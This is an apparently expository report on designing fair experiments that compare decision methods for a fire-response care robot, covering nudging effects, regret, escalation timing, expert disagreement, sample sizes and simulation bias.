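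How the options are presented also affects what decision models choose. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) had three models buy groceries in a simulated online shop. When nothing steered them toward the target product, the models chose it 47% to 49% of the time. When the shop had preselected it, they chose it 97.5% to 99.9% of the time. If the robot's software marked the blanket as the default, a model might choose it only for that reason, and the result would look like expert recognition. The list of actions should therefore have no default, and its order should change from run to run.

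Faster decisions don't always make an agent finish its tasks faster. Duan and colleagues let Jev choose the next action for a customer-service agent while a language model filled in the details. The typical task time fell from 267 seconds to 161, but the share of tasks completed successfully also fell, from 77.6% to 66.1%. The 95th percentile of task time rose from 696 to 816 seconds because wrong choices led to repeated searches and retries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) estimates that an agent would make about 60 fast decisions in a 20-step task. If each decision is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 60 right is 55%.

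The hybrid robot might limit this problem by using the decision model as a gate that sends unfamiliar fires to slower reasoning. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* examines how much time such a gate saves and at what risk. The main risk is an unusual fire that looks ordinary, because the gate would not send it to slower reasoning.

### Five conditions to vary

Each method should have an advantage in some conditions, and the experiment can show where it disappears:

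| Condition | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | A lift stays safe for 60 seconds | A lift stays safe for 10 seconds |
| Familiarity | The designers have records of similar fires | A type of fire missing from the records, such as a burning battery |
| Reversibility | A failed first measure leaves the other options open | A failed first measure may block the exit |
| Error in the losses | The designers have the right values | The designers value the patient being caught in the fire at 40 instead of 100 |
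| Access to a person | An operator answers in 5 seconds | An operator answers in 60 seconds |

Every design team has to be given the same error in the losses, so that the experiment shows how strongly it affects each method. Giving the wrong value only to the maximisers' designers would be unfair, because the designers of the try-then-escalate robot also need some idea of how bad each harm is when they set its triggers. A value of 40 would lead a maximiser to try the blanket first in some fires where it should lift at once, whereas a queue that experts built from experience might not change.

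The simulated fire must keep burning while the robot decides, because pausing the simulation can change which agent looks safest, as the delivery-robot tests showed. *System1-Arena* (2026) measures how long each model takes to answer and advances the simulated world by that amount. The researchers should measure response times on the hardware the robot would carry, because a model that answers in a tenth of a second in a data centre may be much slower on board.

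### Measuring harm and regret

The test should first report how many patients were caught in the fire, how many were injured by lifting, and how many neighbours were hurt. Adding these harms together requires weights, and the weights can decide which method wins. Suppose that out of every 100 patients, one robot lifts 40 and leaves 3 caught in the fire, while another lifts 30 and leaves 4 caught. The first robot is better only if being caught in the fire is more than ten times as bad as a hurried lift.

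Regret measures how far a robot falls short of the best policy:

Regret = average loss of the robot − average loss of the solver

The solver is a program with unlimited computing time that is given the true probabilities and losses but not the outcome of each fire. When a lift works only 60% of the time after a failed blanket, the solver chooses to lift at once, with an expected loss of 15. A robot that starts with the blanket has an expected loss of 21, so its regret is 6.

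A solver that also knew in advance whether each blanket would work could reduce the average loss to 6.6. Even the best possible policy would have a regret of 8.4 against this solver, because no robot can know that much. This version of regret helps judge what a better sensor would be worth, but it would make a sound decision look poor.

Regret also favours expected utility, because it scores the robots by the quantity that the maximisers minimise. The researchers can reduce this bias by recalculating regret for a range of weights. A robot that causes less of every harm wins whatever the weights are. But if the winner changes within the range that reasonable people would accept, the result depends on a disagreement about values that more runs cannot settle.

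### Late and needless escalation

The solver also provides a standard for escalation. A robot escalates late if it stays with a measure after the solver would have moved on, and the researchers can count the delay in seconds. It escalates needlessly if it moves on when the solver would have stayed. The researchers should separately count moves to a more drastic measure, to slower thinking and to a person, since a robot could be too quick to call the nurse but too slow to abandon the blanket.

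Testers should judge each decision by what the robot could have known at the time. In the earlier example, the robot should give up on the blanket once the chance that the fire is still burning exceeds one in nine. A robot that lifts the patient when the chance is one in five has acted correctly, even if the fire was already out. Scoring by hindsight would count the lift as needless and push designers to make the robot wait longer before lifting.

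The researchers should report the decision latency of the slowest runs as well as the average. They should also record how long the whole emergency lasted, because a robot that chooses quickly but badly may need several more attempts.

### Why outcome and process need separate scores

The outcome of a single run is a poor guide to the quality of a robot's decision, because the robot can throw water on burning oil without causing harm, or choose well and still fail. Luck mostly averages out over thousands of runs, but a rare violation may never cause harm during the test. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiedGovBench* that a robot can complete its task while breaking a rule, recovering unsafely from a failure or leaving no adequate record of its actions. They propose scoring seven aspects of control separately, including unauthorised actions, recovery, the speed of human intervention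 and the completeness of records.

Suppose a robot crosses its ceiling in 2% of fires, and one crossing in 50 injures somebody. In 3,000 runs, the researchers would see about 60 crossings but only one or two injuries. They would therefore find the fault much sooner from the process score than from the outcome score.

A process score can also favour one method. It would favour try-then-escalate if it gave points for trying a mild measure first, and the maximisers if it gave points for comparing all the options. The score should cover only conduct that matters under either method, such as staying below the ceiling, noticing that a measure has failed and accepting a person's order to stop. A good process score cannot make up for a poor outcome, because an agent can follow a bad procedure perfectly and still harm people.

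### When experts disagree

The solver can't determine how much worse a burn is than a broken hip. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has a programme called In the Moment for decisions of this sort. DARPA (2023) describes them as decisions with no correct answer, which trusted people disagree about and have to make under uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. Its main example is battlefield triage, in which medics choose whom to treat first.

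The programme measures how a person tends to decide and then sets an AI to decide in the same way. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the aim is to find out whether people become more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI that resembles them. McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Two are how far a medic prioritises patients who were not to blame for the incident and how far the medic favours members of their own unit. The other two concern the medic's own safety and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones.

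Kitware (2025), a software company in the programme, calculates alignment as one minus the difference between the AI's average score on an attribute and the target. If the target is 0.8 and the AI averages 0.6, the alignment is 0.8. Kitware reports that adjusting its AI raised alignment by 31% on average. But a medic who always takes a middle course and one who alternates between extremes can have the same average, so Cohn and colleagues compare the whole spread of choices.

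The published results support a link between alignment and trust, though a modest one:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues, trial run | 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics | Alignment did not significantly predict trust |
| Cohn and colleagues, later study | Not stated | Alignment predicted trust for saving the most lives, but not for patients' quality of life |
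| McVay and colleagues | 64 military medical staff | Correlation between alignment and trust of 0.22 to 0.23 |

Cohn and colleagues used about 12 questions per attribute in the trial run, although their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. When they rescored the later study with a new method, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. Because they developed that method after seeing the weak result, a study with new participants would test it better.

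A correlation of 0.22 means alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. McVay and colleagues report a clearer result from forced choices, in which participants picked the aligned AI over the unadjusted one 85% of the time. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, found a similar tendency in 263 civilians without medical training. Their odds of reporting higher trust were 1.87 times as high when the AI's choices matched their own. British trials in October 2025 used the same approach, and participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

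These studies measure whether people trust an AI that decides as they do, not whether patients fare better. A medic who favours his own unit may trust an AI that shares his bias. For the burning flat, the researchers should ask patients, nurses and firefighters beforehand how bad they consider each harm, then score every robot using each person's answers. The experts who supply the queue for try-then-escalate should not be among those asked, because that robot would then score higher for copying the people who judge it.

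### How many fires

If a robot has no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

Comparing two robots takes more runs when failures are rare. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed per robot is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

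The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs per robot |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

Testing every combination of the five conditions gives 32 settings. Running each of the four robots 2,300 times in each setting takes 294,400 runs, which 100 computers would finish in about two days at a minute per run. Comparing all six pairs of robots increases the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number of runs per robot in each setting from 2,300 to about 3,600.

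Testing every robot on the same fires can reduce the number of fires needed. If the better robot fails only in fires where the other one also fails, about 800 fires are enough to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% failure rate.

Repeating the same kitchen has the opposite effect, because another fire there adds less information than a fire in a new kitchen. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 fires in each of 100 kitchens, and results within a kitchen have a correlation of 0.1. The runs provide only as much information as about 770 independent ones, and if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.4%.

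### Tuning both sides equally

If a team spends a year improving one robot and a week on the other, the test will mostly measure the difference in effort. Supporters of each method should build their own robots, with the same records, computing budget and number of practice fires. A third group should design the test fires and keep them secret until both teams have finished. The American comparison of ACAS X with TCAS lacked this separation because the team compared them on recordings it had already used to adjust ACAS X.

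The optimizer's curse also applies when a team picks the best of many versions. Suppose it tries ten versions that each fail in 2% of fires and tests each in 1,000 runs. By luck alone, the best one will appear to fail in only about 1.3%. The team can use those runs to pick a version, but the score it publishes for that version must come from new fires.

### From simulation to real kitchens

If the simulator uses the same equations as the maximisers, they have a perfect model of the fire, which no real robot has. A separate team should therefore build the test simulator, using different assumptions about how fires spread and how people move. Some fires should also include events that neither design team knows about. A method that wins in both simulators is less likely to have won because of one set of assumptions.

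Real burns with a dummy patient can check the simulation, but there will never be enough of them to compare the two methods on rare failures. Even after 60 burns without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. The burns are more useful for measuring the inputs, such as how long the robot takes to lay the blanket and how often it overlooks a live fire. In the earlier example, starting with the blanket stopped being the better choice once the robot missed about 19% of failures. If it missed 3 of 60 failed blankets, the 95% range for the true miss rate would be about 1% to 14%, low enough to support trying the blanket first.
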